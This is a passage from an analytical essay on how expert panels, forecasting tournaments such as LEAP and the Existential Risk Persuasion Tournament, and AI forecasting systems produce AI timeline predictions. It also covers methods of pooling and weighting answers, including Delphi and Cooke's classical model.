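The score of 12 to two is less decisive than it appears. Only five of the 12 studies reported significant gains in accuracy, and two of those five may have used the same data. The other seven gave weaker support, such as an improvement on most questions but not all. The score also doesn't measure how large the gains were. Rowe and Wright warn that the gain is sometimes small and may not justify the time and expense.

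The tasks are a bigger problem for anyone interested in AI. Most of the experimenters used students, and many asked them almanac questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter. These are convenient because the experimenter can look up the answer. But somebody in the group may half remember it, which can't happen with a forecast of when AI will be able to do a radiologist's job.

This difference affects the best explanation of why Delphi works. In this theory, the people who know most keep their answers while the others move towards the average, so the average shifts towards the better-informed answers. Suppose two panellists know that a figure is about 100 and three others guess 40. The average is 64. If the three guessers then move to 64 and the other two don't change their answers, the average rises to about 78. In their 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that the more accurate panellists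 changed their answers less.

On AI milestones, though, the people who hold firm may simply be stubborn. If the three guessers had held firm and the other two had moved to 64, the average would have fallen to about 50, and the panel would have converged just as closely.

A few of the experiments came closer to AI forecasting, and their results are mixed. One team found that Delphi improved predictions of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. Another found that Delphi did better than face-to-face discussion on almanac questions but worse on forecasts. Computing staff and naval personnel who estimated almanac figures became more accurate over the rounds in their own field and less accurate outside it. In a 1970 study of a complex software estimate, a face-to-face group did substantially better than an anonymous one.

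A sponsor can reasonably expect a Delphi to be somewhat more accurate than a single round with the same panel if the panellists know different things and exchange reasons. The experiments give much less support for relying on a Delphi to forecast a date twenty years away, because the experimenters needed questions they could score before their projects ended.

### Sackman's critique and the replies

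Sackman, the harshest critic of Delphi, also worked at RAND. *Delphi Critique* (Sackman, 1975) examined about 150 Delphi studies and concluded that institutions, companies and governments should stop using the method until somebody had validated it.

Much of the critique applies ordinary questionnaire standards to Delphi studies. Delphi organisers rarely said how they had chosen their experts or how many had dropped out, and they published medians without margins of error. They also treated the last-round answers as independent opinions. After the first round, each panellist has seen the others' answers, so ten people who agree in the third round are much weaker evidence than ten who agreed before seeing any feedback. This is a good reason to publish the first-round answers.

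Sackman also argued that anonymity leaves nobody accountable. The organiser can claim to have only reported what the experts said, the experts are nameless, and the user can claim to have followed the best advice available. In 1973, consultants working for the US government used Delphi to set a safe limit for asbestos in workplace air. According to a magazine report, only one member of the health panel had never received pay or research funding from the asbestos industry. Anonymous rounds can't correct for a panel like that. The remedy is to publish the panel's membership and interests while keeping each person's answers private.

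The claim that experts forecast no better than anyone else is less convincing. Sackman asked graduate students to rank the 1964 automation and science items, and their rankings typically correlated at about 0.70 with the experts' (1 would be identical). This shows that students and experts thought alike, but it doesn't compare their accuracy. The students also answered about six years after the experts, when some items must have been easier to place.

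In a thesis on short-term economic forecasts, the more experienced group was more accurate in 20 comparisons and less accurate in 10. Sackman considered this marginal evidence for expertise at best. With so few comparisons, a real advantage could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The evidence supports doubting that experts are much better at predicting complex social change, but it does not support his book's conclusion that the idea of an expert is "virtually meaningless" in that area.

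Joseph Coates replied in 1975 that Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi is a way to reach considered judgement on questions that data can't settle. That is a fair defence of using Delphi to consider what a government should do, but it doesn't help a ministry that wants to know when an AI capability will arrive, because the date it is given will turn out to be right or wrong.

Gordon and Helmer had already made a more practical defence. They argued that ambiguous questions, doubtful expertise and biased answers affect committees and private advisers at least as much, and that those alternatives leave no record for a critic to examine. Sackman could criticise the automation panel's chart in detail eleven years later because the organisers had printed it, along with their questionnaires.

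Rowe and Wright acknowledge the criticism that the early studies were sloppy, but they argue that later experimenters tested poor imitations of Delphi, using students instead of experts and giving participants averages instead of reasons. They are probably right, but if so, the 12 Delphi wins in their own tally aren't wins for proper Delphis either.

### Using Delphi for AI now

Structured expert judgement may be more reliable on what AI can do today than on what it will do later. Rowe and Wright cite earlier evidence that expert opinion is better for assessing current levels than for predicting change. The OECD has asked experts to rate how well current AI would do on tests written for people. Repeating the exercise with the same test would produce a record of change, but someone would still have to judge whether the trend will continue.

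If a current model can take a test, there is little point in asking experts to guess its score. Experts are more useful for judging work that no test covers, such as deciding which of a patient's old scans to compare with the new one. A ministry could have its panel rate today's systems on twenty such tasks before asking when AI will reach any capability. The ratings may show that panellists who disagree about 2035 also disagree about what current systems can do, which is much easier to check.

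An objection that one of the 1964 panellists raised also applies to forecasts of AI. If a confident forecast attracts money that makes the event more likely, the panel seems unable to state a correct probability. Gordon and Helmer answered with simple algebra. Let *f*(*x*) be the chance that the event happens if the panel publishes a probability of *x*. The panel then needs to publish a value for which *f*(*x*) = *x*.

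Suppose publishing a forecast makes an event's chance 20% plus half the published figure. A forecast of 30% would be wrong because the chance would become 35%, but a forecast of 40% would match the resulting chance. This answers the logical objection that a forecast can't be right if publishing it changes the chance, but a real panel would have to guess how strongly investors will react. Looking for a matching figure also doesn't stop a panellist from exaggerating to attract investment.

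Organisers can now use a language model to sort panellists' reasons between rounds, as a panellist, or to simulate the whole panel. Sorting is the safest use, as long as a person checks that the summary includes the minority's arguments. A model used as a panellist can bring up evidence the others have missed, but organisers should report its predicted date separately so that users can see the human median.

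Replacing the whole panel with copies of a model is harder to justify. Twenty copies told to answer as radiologists, engineers and regulators have all learned from the same data, so they may converge quickly because their answers differed little to begin with. A simulated panel that reproduces a human panel's median shows only that it can imitate people, and a perfect imitation of the 1964 panel would have repeated its mistaken forecast of 1990. A proper test would compare the errors of a simulated panel, a human panel and a single query to the same model on the same questions. All the questions would be about events that happened after the model's training ended.

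## Running a standing panel or forecasting tournament

A Delphi study ends when its answers settle, but a standing panel runs for months or years. If the median forecast moves from 2040 to 2035, the organisers can compare each person's old and new answers, which they couldn't do if they drew a new sample each time.

Most panels also ask for written reasons, which show the sponsor what a date depends on and help the organisers catch misreadings that a percentage alone would not reveal. Murphy and colleagues had to drop one of their panel's questions, on AI in American classrooms, because many people had misinterpreted it.

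Scoring gives panellists feedback and gives users a record to check. In a tournament, the organisers also reward the best forecasters. But they can only score a forecast once its question has resolved, which makes it hard to reward good forecasts about 2050.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity this century, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It had 172 questions and 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 2025).

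The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read another team's written summary of its forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. For distant questions, they rewarded participants for correctly predicting what others would say. They also gave prizes for persuasive explanations, so everyone had a reason to try to change the other side's mind.

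Few participants in the tournament changed their minds, and the organisers found minimal convergence after months of debate. Participants disagreed most about AI. In the institute's main report on the tournament, published in 2023, the median expert on AI gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

In the 1964 Delphi, by contrast, the ranges narrowed between rounds. The superforecasters in 2022 could see that the experts were far more worried, and read why, but didn't change their forecasts. Perhaps they had too little time to examine any one argument, with 172 questions to answer in about four months. The two groups may also have started from such different views of how often predictions of catastrophe come true that no argument about AI could bring them to agree. In either case, a sponsor shouldn't assume that putting experts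 and good forecasters in the same team will produce an agreed figure.

### How LEAP works

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years, with a new survey, or wave, roughly every month. Each wave has five or six questions. Some ask for the probability of an event, and others ask for 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts of a quantity, such as AI's share of electricity use.

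Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people from policy institutes. Twelve had appeared on Time magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. The organisers sought the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. They added superforecasters and a large sample of the American public for comparison.

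| Group | People | Median time per survey | Pay per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | 44 minutes | $167 |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 90 minutes | $83 |
| Public | 1,400 | 29 minutes | $8 |

The recorded times are probably too low, because the clock stopped whenever someone left the survey page, even to look something up. Still, the median expert spent nearly three times as long as respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, on fewer questions. Over three waves, participants wrote 1.7 million words explaining their answers. The experts' explanations averaged 92 words per answer, and 25% ran past 100 words, compared with 47% of the superforecasters'.

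The organisers also award prizes for accuracy and for the best-written reasons. People and language models judge the reasons together, using criteria the organisers keep secret so that nobody can write to please the judges.

A monthly commitment puts many people off. The organisers' lists named 4,013 experts, of whom 280, or 7%, completed a survey. Another 59 respondents came by other routes, such as recommendations from people already invited. Only 3% of those listed for their industry work took part, against 11% of those listed for policy work. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 18% of the organisers' original target group but 8% of the first wave's respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, made up 14% of the target group and 28% of the respondents.

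Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting, which means counting some people's answers more heavily so that the sample resembles the target group. They counted each lab employee's answers roughly double. The main results hardly changed, so the surplus of effective altruists didn't explain them. Reweighting can't show whether the lab employees who agreed to take part think like the many who didn't. The AI Impacts comparisons had the same limit.

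Differences between the four expert groups were small and rarely statistically significant. The superforecasters expected only slightly less progress than the experts. This is mildly reassuring for a sponsor, because the forecasts don't seem to depend much on whether economists or computer scientists make them, though they could still be inaccurate.

### What the panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

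LEAP can't yet show whether the panel's forecast date for AGI has changed, because the first wave had no matching question. The organisers did repeat a question from summer 2025 about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. It uses a ten-level scale by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both waves, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

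These shifts are modest. Of the people who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level. A sponsor shouldn't take the rise to mean that forecasters expect AGI sooner, since a person can expect AI to matter more without changing their AGI timeline.

The next two waves didn't produce a newer forecast of when AGI will arrive. Wave 9 ran in May and June and covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Wave 10 ran in June and July and covered health, wealth and happiness (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*).

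New results can make some answers out of date even in a monthly panel. During Wave 8, METR published a time horizon for a new Anthropic model that was twice as long as the best one the organisers had given as a starting point. Panellists who answered in the last three days could have known this, unlike those who answered in April. Organisers should record the date of each answer and check whether early and late answers differ.

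### Dropout and fatigue

Standing panels lose members, as Delphi studies do. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing a wave of LEAP fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by 4% between the second and third.

The first figure, a 23% drop, is hard to reconcile with the others. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, so a 23% drop would mean that about 360 had completed Wave 1, but only 339 completed any of the first three waves. Unless the two documents count completions differently, the drop was at most about 18%.

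Of the experts and superforecasters who could have answered both Wave 1 and Wave 8, at least 66% (264 people) did. That is good retention after nine months of unusually demanding surveys. To check for bias, the organisers of any panel can compare the first-wave forecasts of those who stayed and those who left. If the median forecast of those who left was ten years later, their leaving explains part of the change in the raw median.

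Fatigue is hard to detect because tired panellists still send in answers. The signs are shorter explanations, less time spent on the form, rounder numbers and forecasts copied unchanged from last time. None is conclusive, since a panellist may repeat "2040" because they still believe it. A better check is to recruit some new members every year and give them the same questions. If the new members spend twice as long and answer differently, the old members may be tired, or serving on the panel may have changed how they think.

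Long-serving members are no longer independent of one another, just as Delphi panellists are not after the first round. LEAP panellists can see each wave's published results, so by the tenth wave they could have adjusted their forecasts towards the median nine times. The organisers can't prevent this without hiding the results, but they can ask new members to forecast before reading them.

### Conditional forecasts

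A conditional forecast gives the chance of one thing if another happens. Users tend to forget the "if". The Forecasting Research Institute's own heading for the Wave 8 result describes a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050". But the experts gave 2050 on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which they thought only 80% likely. Multiplying the two gives the overall chances:

| Date | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
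|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, about seven years after the date in the heading. This is an approximation, because it combines medians from two separate questions. The organisers could get a better estimate by multiplying each panellist's two answers and then taking the median of the products.

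The same misreading can happen with nearer dates. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050, and a 50% chance that, if such an event does happen, it happens by 2035. The overall chance by 2035 is therefore about 31% (half of 62%), but a hurried reader could easily report it as 50%.

In Wave 9, experts also made forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. The median expert gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is rapid, and a 1% chance if it is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the experts' overall figure at 2%, so quoting the 5% without its condition would more than double the panel's estimate.

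A user can also mistake a conditional forecast for a claim about causes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes because a bad economy helps the Democrats win, even if they don't harm the economy. Similarly, worlds with rapid AI progress may also be ones where rival governments have abandoned safety rules. Slowing AI down would then reduce the risk by less than the gap between 5% and 1% suggests.

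The simplest remedy is to publish the overall probability beside every conditional one. For a policy question, the organisers should also ask panellists what else would differ between the two scenarios, to learn how much of the gap they attribute to the speed of AI itself.

### Paying for forecasts of 2050

Organisers reward honest forecasts with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people their highest expected reward when they state what they really believe. Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that people forecast more accurately when such a rule determines their reward. That evidence has to come from questions with known answers.

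Organisers can't offer a useful reward today for an accurate forecast about 2050. A promise of £1,000 in 24 years is worth about £310 now at 5% interest. The panellist also has to believe that they will be alive, that the organisers will still exist, and that money will still matter much in a world with the AI they are forecasting. So most people have no financial reason to think hard about 2050, or to resist giving the date that suits their politics or their employer.

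A panel can ask the same people short-range and long-range questions, then give more weight to the long-range forecasts of those who do well on the short-range ones. LEAP's organisers plan to study whether short-term accuracy is correlated with particular long-term views. But skill at forecasting one year ahead may not carry over to forecasting twenty years ahead. The method also can't help choose between groups that do equally well on the short-range questions. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 2022 tournament's near-term questions, so their scores gave no reason to prefer either group's forecast for 2100.

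Short-range and long-range forecasts can be linked more closely if the short-range event is evidence about the long-range one. Suppose a radiologist gives a 30% chance that AI will report most scans unaided by 2040, and a 25% chance that software will pass a large hospital trial by 2028. She says she would raise the 30% to 60% if the software passes. To be consistent, she would have to lower it to 20% if the software doesn't pass, because 25% of 60% plus 75% of 20% is 30%. In 2028 the ministry will know which figure to use, and can ask her again to see whether she changes her forecast as much as she said she would.

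This gives the ministry an early signal, but the organisers can score only the 25%, because the 60% and the 20% remain opinions about 2040. People may also choose a trial that is easy to score but has little bearing on the long-range question, in which case the result should hardly change anyone's forecast.

Another remedy, used in the 2022 tournament, is to have each forecaster predict another group's median answer and pay them more the closer they get. The organisers can pay as soon as everyone has answered. The hope is that careful forecasters who expect the other group to be careful too will predict what they believe is true, because that is where the answers are most likely to agree.

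When forecasters are rewarded for matching another group's answer, it is easier for them to converge on something like the last published median than on the truth. The method also penalises unusual knowledge. A radiologist who thinks the right date is 2043, but expects the other group to say 2034, earns most by answering 2034, so what she knows about rare diseases never reaches the ministry. Forecasters can also earn a lot by predicting a mistake that nearly everyone shares.

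Organisers can reduce this loss by asking each person for their own belief and a prediction of the other group's median, and awarding the prize only for the prediction. Their own belief then earns no reward, which brings back the original problem, though people who have already done the research for the prize may give a more considered belief. Prizes for good written reasons also encourage work that a judge can assess now, but a well-argued case for 2050 can still be wrong, and language models have made well-argued cases easy to produce.

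None of these schemes fully works, so a sponsor with a small budget would do best to pay for short-range forecasts and written reasons. These at least show how much care the forecasters take.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete with human panels. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on forecasting events that have not yet happened. In October 2025, superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

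The best AI system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap in accuracy like the one observed about 41% of the time. The figure is about 15% for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, so they could well be slightly less accurate than the superforecasters.

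The human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, though teams who discuss and update do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

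Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy betting markets. About half the test's question types come from prediction platforms, and the systems have access to the current market probability. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten the market price. Those forecasters include the superforecaster median, so the result is not evidence that people forecast better than AI systems. The result does matter to a sponsor whose question has no market, because there is no price to rely on.

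Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a more recent comparison, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots, on the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the ten best, so anyone combining AI forecasts should choose systems by their track records rather than add more of them.

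The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-range questions about public events. But Alexander says that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it has since solved one. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts had. Matching superforecasters is therefore weaker evidence that a forecaster can predict AI progress than that it can predict elections.

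AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested this about a year before Alexander wrote, in November 2026. Researchers there expected gradual improvement but still thought the systems were behind top superforecasters.

### What a panel should now cost

At its published rates, LEAP would pay participants about $870,000 for a year of 12 waves if everyone answered every time, including $678,000 to the experts. Prizes and staff would cost extra. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks.

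AI models can produce forecasts far more often than human panels can. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of catastrophic risks, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), collects new forecasts from several models every week. The institute notes that models can answer for many dates and levels of severity without tiring, and calls this a supplement to asking people.

A health ministry with a panel of thirty could use the same division of labour. At LEAP's expert rate, each wave would cost about $5,000, or $60,000 a year for monthly waves. The ministry could instead hold two waves a year and have AI systems forecast the short-range questions every week in between. If a weekly forecast moved by more than ten percentage points, the organisers would call an extra wave to ask the panel whether the news changes its long-range date. With one extra wave, the fees would total about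 $15,000 a year.

The panellists would still supply information that no model can look up, such as how often radiologists at their own hospitals overrule the software. The ministry should publish the panellists' forecasts separately from the AI systems' and score both on the same short-range questions. After two or three years, it would have its own evidence about which forecasts to rely on, and could cut the panel's survey waves further or bring them back.

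## Combining many answers into one forecast

The date a sponsor quotes can depend heavily on how the experts' answers are combined. Müller and Bostrom asked experts for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081.

### From three points to a curve

Half the respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey named years and half named probabilities. Analysts can't average these raw answers, so they fit a curve to the three points each person gave to get that person's probability for every year.

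Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at 0%, rise, and level off towards 100%. Two numbers define each curve. One sets its shape, and the other stretches it over a longer or shorter period. For each respondent, a computer looks for the curve that makes this sum as small as possible:

(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))²

Here *p* is the respondent's probability for *t* years ahead, and *F*(*t*) is the height of the curve at that point.

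A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly, but usually not three. Adamczewski found that the typical fit was acceptable but that more than 15% were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The gap is only ten percentage points, but it changes the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. The fitting method minimized squared gaps, which count ten percentage points the same near certainty as near 50%, so it often matched two points and missed the 10% or 90% point badly.

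Adamczewski tried a fitting rule that counts errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, and then a more flexible curve that passes through all three points. The flexible curves are Adamczewski's own proprietary product, so Adamczewski had some incentive to find that they mattered. But neither change made much difference to the combined forecast, probably because most of the original fits were good enough.

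Whichever curve the analyst fits, the analyst is supplying parts of the forecast that respondents never described. The problem is larger in LEAP, which asks experts for their 25th and 75th percentiles, because half of each expert's probability lies outside that range. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable there.

### What moved the HLMI date

Grace and colleagues pooled the curves by taking the mean probability for each year, then finding the year in which that mean reached 50%. Adamczewski used the median for each year instead, and also merged the answers about HLMI (all tasks) with those about full automation of labor (FAOL, all occupations), weighting the two questions equally.

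| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both questions merged | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The survey's authors published 2116 for FAOL. Adamczewski's table has 2110 for the same method.)

Merging the two questions accounts for nearly all of the shift from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski kept them separate and changed only the curves and the pooling rule, the 50% dates stayed very close to the published ones. But pooling by the median gave later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, which made the combined forecast look more certain.

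The date of 2843 comes from averaging the answers of a split group. Adamczewski found that answers about the chance of FAOL by 2100 formed two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. If more than a fifth of respondents give a chance close to zero, the mean can't reach 80%, even if everyone else is certain.

Adamczewski argues for merging the HLMI and FAOL questions because they are different wordings of one question and readers will pick a single date anyway. Of 20 articles citing the survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates and 13 gave neither. But if respondents had different events in mind, the merged date of 2073 isn't a forecast of either. It seems safer to publish both dates and offer the merged one as a third. Adamczewski expresses "moderate" confidence that merging is an improvement and "very low" confidence that the median is.

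AI Impacts released the new charts and code in December 2024, so anyone can now rerun the analysis with other choices, many of which remain untried. For some charts, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) took the median of each parameter of the fitted curves. This can combine the shape of one person's curve with the scale of another's, producing a curve that matches nobody's opinion.

### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

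Suppose three experts put the chance that AI will reach a milestone by 2030 at 5%, 30% and 90%. The mean is (5 + 30 + 90) / 3, or about 42%. The median is the middle answer, 30%.

A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, starts by turning each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). The analyst multiplies the *n* experts' odds together, takes the *n*th root, and turns the result back into a probability:

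*o* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and then *p* = *o* / (1 + *o*)

The three experts' odds are 0.053, 0.429 and 9. Their product is 0.203, and its cube root is 0.588. Converting these odds to a probability gives 0.588 / 1.588, or about 37%.

The rules differ more when one expert's answer changes:

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 30%, 90% | 42% | 30% | 37% |
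| 0.1%, 30%, 90% | 40% | 30% | 14% |
| 5%, 60%, 90% | 52% | 60% | 47% |

The mean is defensible when the sponsor thinks each expert is equally likely to have the right view of AI. It also suits a ministry that would suffer from an early arrival, because it gives the 90% forecast its full weight. Mean probabilities for a set of exclusive outcomes also add up to 100%, which is why Murphy and colleagues used means for their slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. But the mean of several well-calibrated forecasts is not itself well calibrated, and is usually too close to 50%.

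The median works well for a large survey where some people misread the question, because a few extreme answers barely move it. With only three experts, it discards most of the information in their answers, and the forecast doubles if the middle answer rises from 30% to 60%.

The geometric mean of odds makes sense when people mean their extreme probabilities literally. An expert who says 0.1% is claiming to be much more certain than one who says 5%, and only this rule gives that difference much weight. That is reasonable for forecasters with long records of scored forecasts, but in a survey, a single careless answer of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%. Adamczewski couldn't use the rule on the 2023 answers because, for nearly every year, many of the fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100%.

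An analyst can limit the influence of extreme answers by capping them, but the choice of cap then largely determines the result. Adamczewski found that the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the ordinary mean if every answer below about 10% counted as 10% and every answer above about 90% counted as 90%. Using the ordinary mean is therefore roughly like disregarding any confidence beyond 90%.

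Organisers should choose the rule for combining answers before they see any of them. Otherwise they can pick whichever result the sponsor would prefer, whether 30%, 37% or 42%.

Averaging years is much harder to defend than averaging probabilities. When respondents were asked for the year by which full automation of labor would have a 50% chance of happening, their median answer was 70 years ahead and their mean was 784,000. Since "never" counted as 100 million years, fewer than one such answer in a hundred is enough to produce that mean.

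Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can produce a range that all of them consider very unlikely. If one expert is 90% sure of a date between 2028 and 2032 and another is 90% sure of one between 2048 and 2052, the averaged range is 2038 to 2042. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call this method a common and "rather severe mistake". Averaging the two experts' probabilities instead keeps both periods in the forecast.

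Even a sponsor who wants only a single figure should ask experts for a range. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their pooled distributions was close to 200. Across 570 such questions, averaging the medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as pooling the full distributions did.

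### Cooke's classical model

The rules so far count every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model, which Cooke began developing at Delft in the 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the procedure:

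1. The organisers write test questions from the experts' field. They know the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten questions, but Hanea and Nane advise at least 15.
2. For every question, test or real, each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bands, to which the expert assigns probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
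3. The analysts work out a calibration score. They find the share *s* of true answers that fell in each band, compare it with the expected share *p*, and add up *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four bands. They multiply the sum by twice the number of test questions and look up the result in a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.
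4. They work out an information score, which is higher when an expert's probability is more concentrated. For each question, they add up *p* × ln(*p*/*r*) over the bands, where *r* is the share of the whole plausible range that the band covers. Then they average over the questions.
5. They multiply the two scores. Experts whose calibration is below a cutoff get no weight, and the rest get weight in proportion to the product.
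6. They take a weighted mean of the experts' distributions for each real question. They also score this combination on the test questions, as if it were another expert, and compare it with an equally weighted one.

Three invented experts who answer ten test questions show how the weights work:

| Expert | True answers in each band | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
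| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 0.004 | 0% |

Expert C gave the most precise answers, but six of the ten true values fell outside C's ranges, when only about one should have. C's score is below the cutoff of 0.05, so C gets no weight. This kind of overconfidence is common, and about three-quarters of the 530 experts in Cooke and colleagues' data also scored below 0.05.

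The difference between A and B is less meaningful. Hanea and Nane show that two experts can score 0.83 and 0.39 even if they gave identical ranges and their medians differed on only four of ten questions. They advise against reading much into such a gap, but step five still doubles one expert's weight because of it.

### Do the weights help outside the test questions?

An expert may do well on test questions by luck, so the method should be tested on questions that weren't used to set the weights. In most studies, the organisers can't wait for the answers to the forecast questions, so Cooke and colleagues used the test questions instead. For each of 49 studies, they set the weights using about 80% of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 42 of the 49 studies.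 If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would happen about once in five million tries.

The researchers also tested whether experts differ in skill. For each study, they shuffled the answers among the panel members 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who each had a random mix of the panel's answers. If the experts' performance differed only by luck, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies.

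This is good evidence that some experts judge their own uncertainty better than others do, but weaker evidence that weighting gives a sponsor a better forecast. Cooke and colleagues scored the forecasts by calibration times information, which is the quantity the weights are designed to raise. On the held-out questions, the equally weighted forecasts were slightly better calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.54 against 0.43, but the performance-weighted forecasts scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower.

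Performance weighting brings a modest gain on a simpler measure, distance from the truth. The errors of the averaged medians were 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted forecasts and 1.46 times as large as those of the equally weighted ones. So most of the improvement came from asking for ranges and pooling them properly. Errors were about 13% larger with equal weights than with performance weights, and that difference is probably an overestimate, because this comparison seems to have used the same questions to set the weights and to test them.

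The weights can also be unstable. A study of ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 test questions, and the analysts calculated weights from different sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight with at least one set. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the set.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the method rewards experts for reporting their beliefs honestly, and how well it performs beyond the test questions. Cooke (2008) called the second issue the most important one Clemen had raised. The 49 studies provide better evidence on it than anything available then, though Cooke is not a neutral judge of the method. Economic forecasters have a related reason for caution, because simple averages often beat elaborate weights in their field, where estimating the weights from a short record adds errors.

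### Test questions for AI timelines

Hanea and Nane sort test questions by whether they concern the same subject as the real question or a neighbouring one, and whether the answer lies in the future or already exists. Suppose the real question is when AI will be able to report most hospital scans without a radiologist's check. The test questions might be:

| | Answer not yet known | Answer exists but is unpublished |
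|---|---|---|
| Same subject | What share of cancers will software miss in a trial that reports next spring? (best) | What share did it miss in a hospital's confidential audit last year? |
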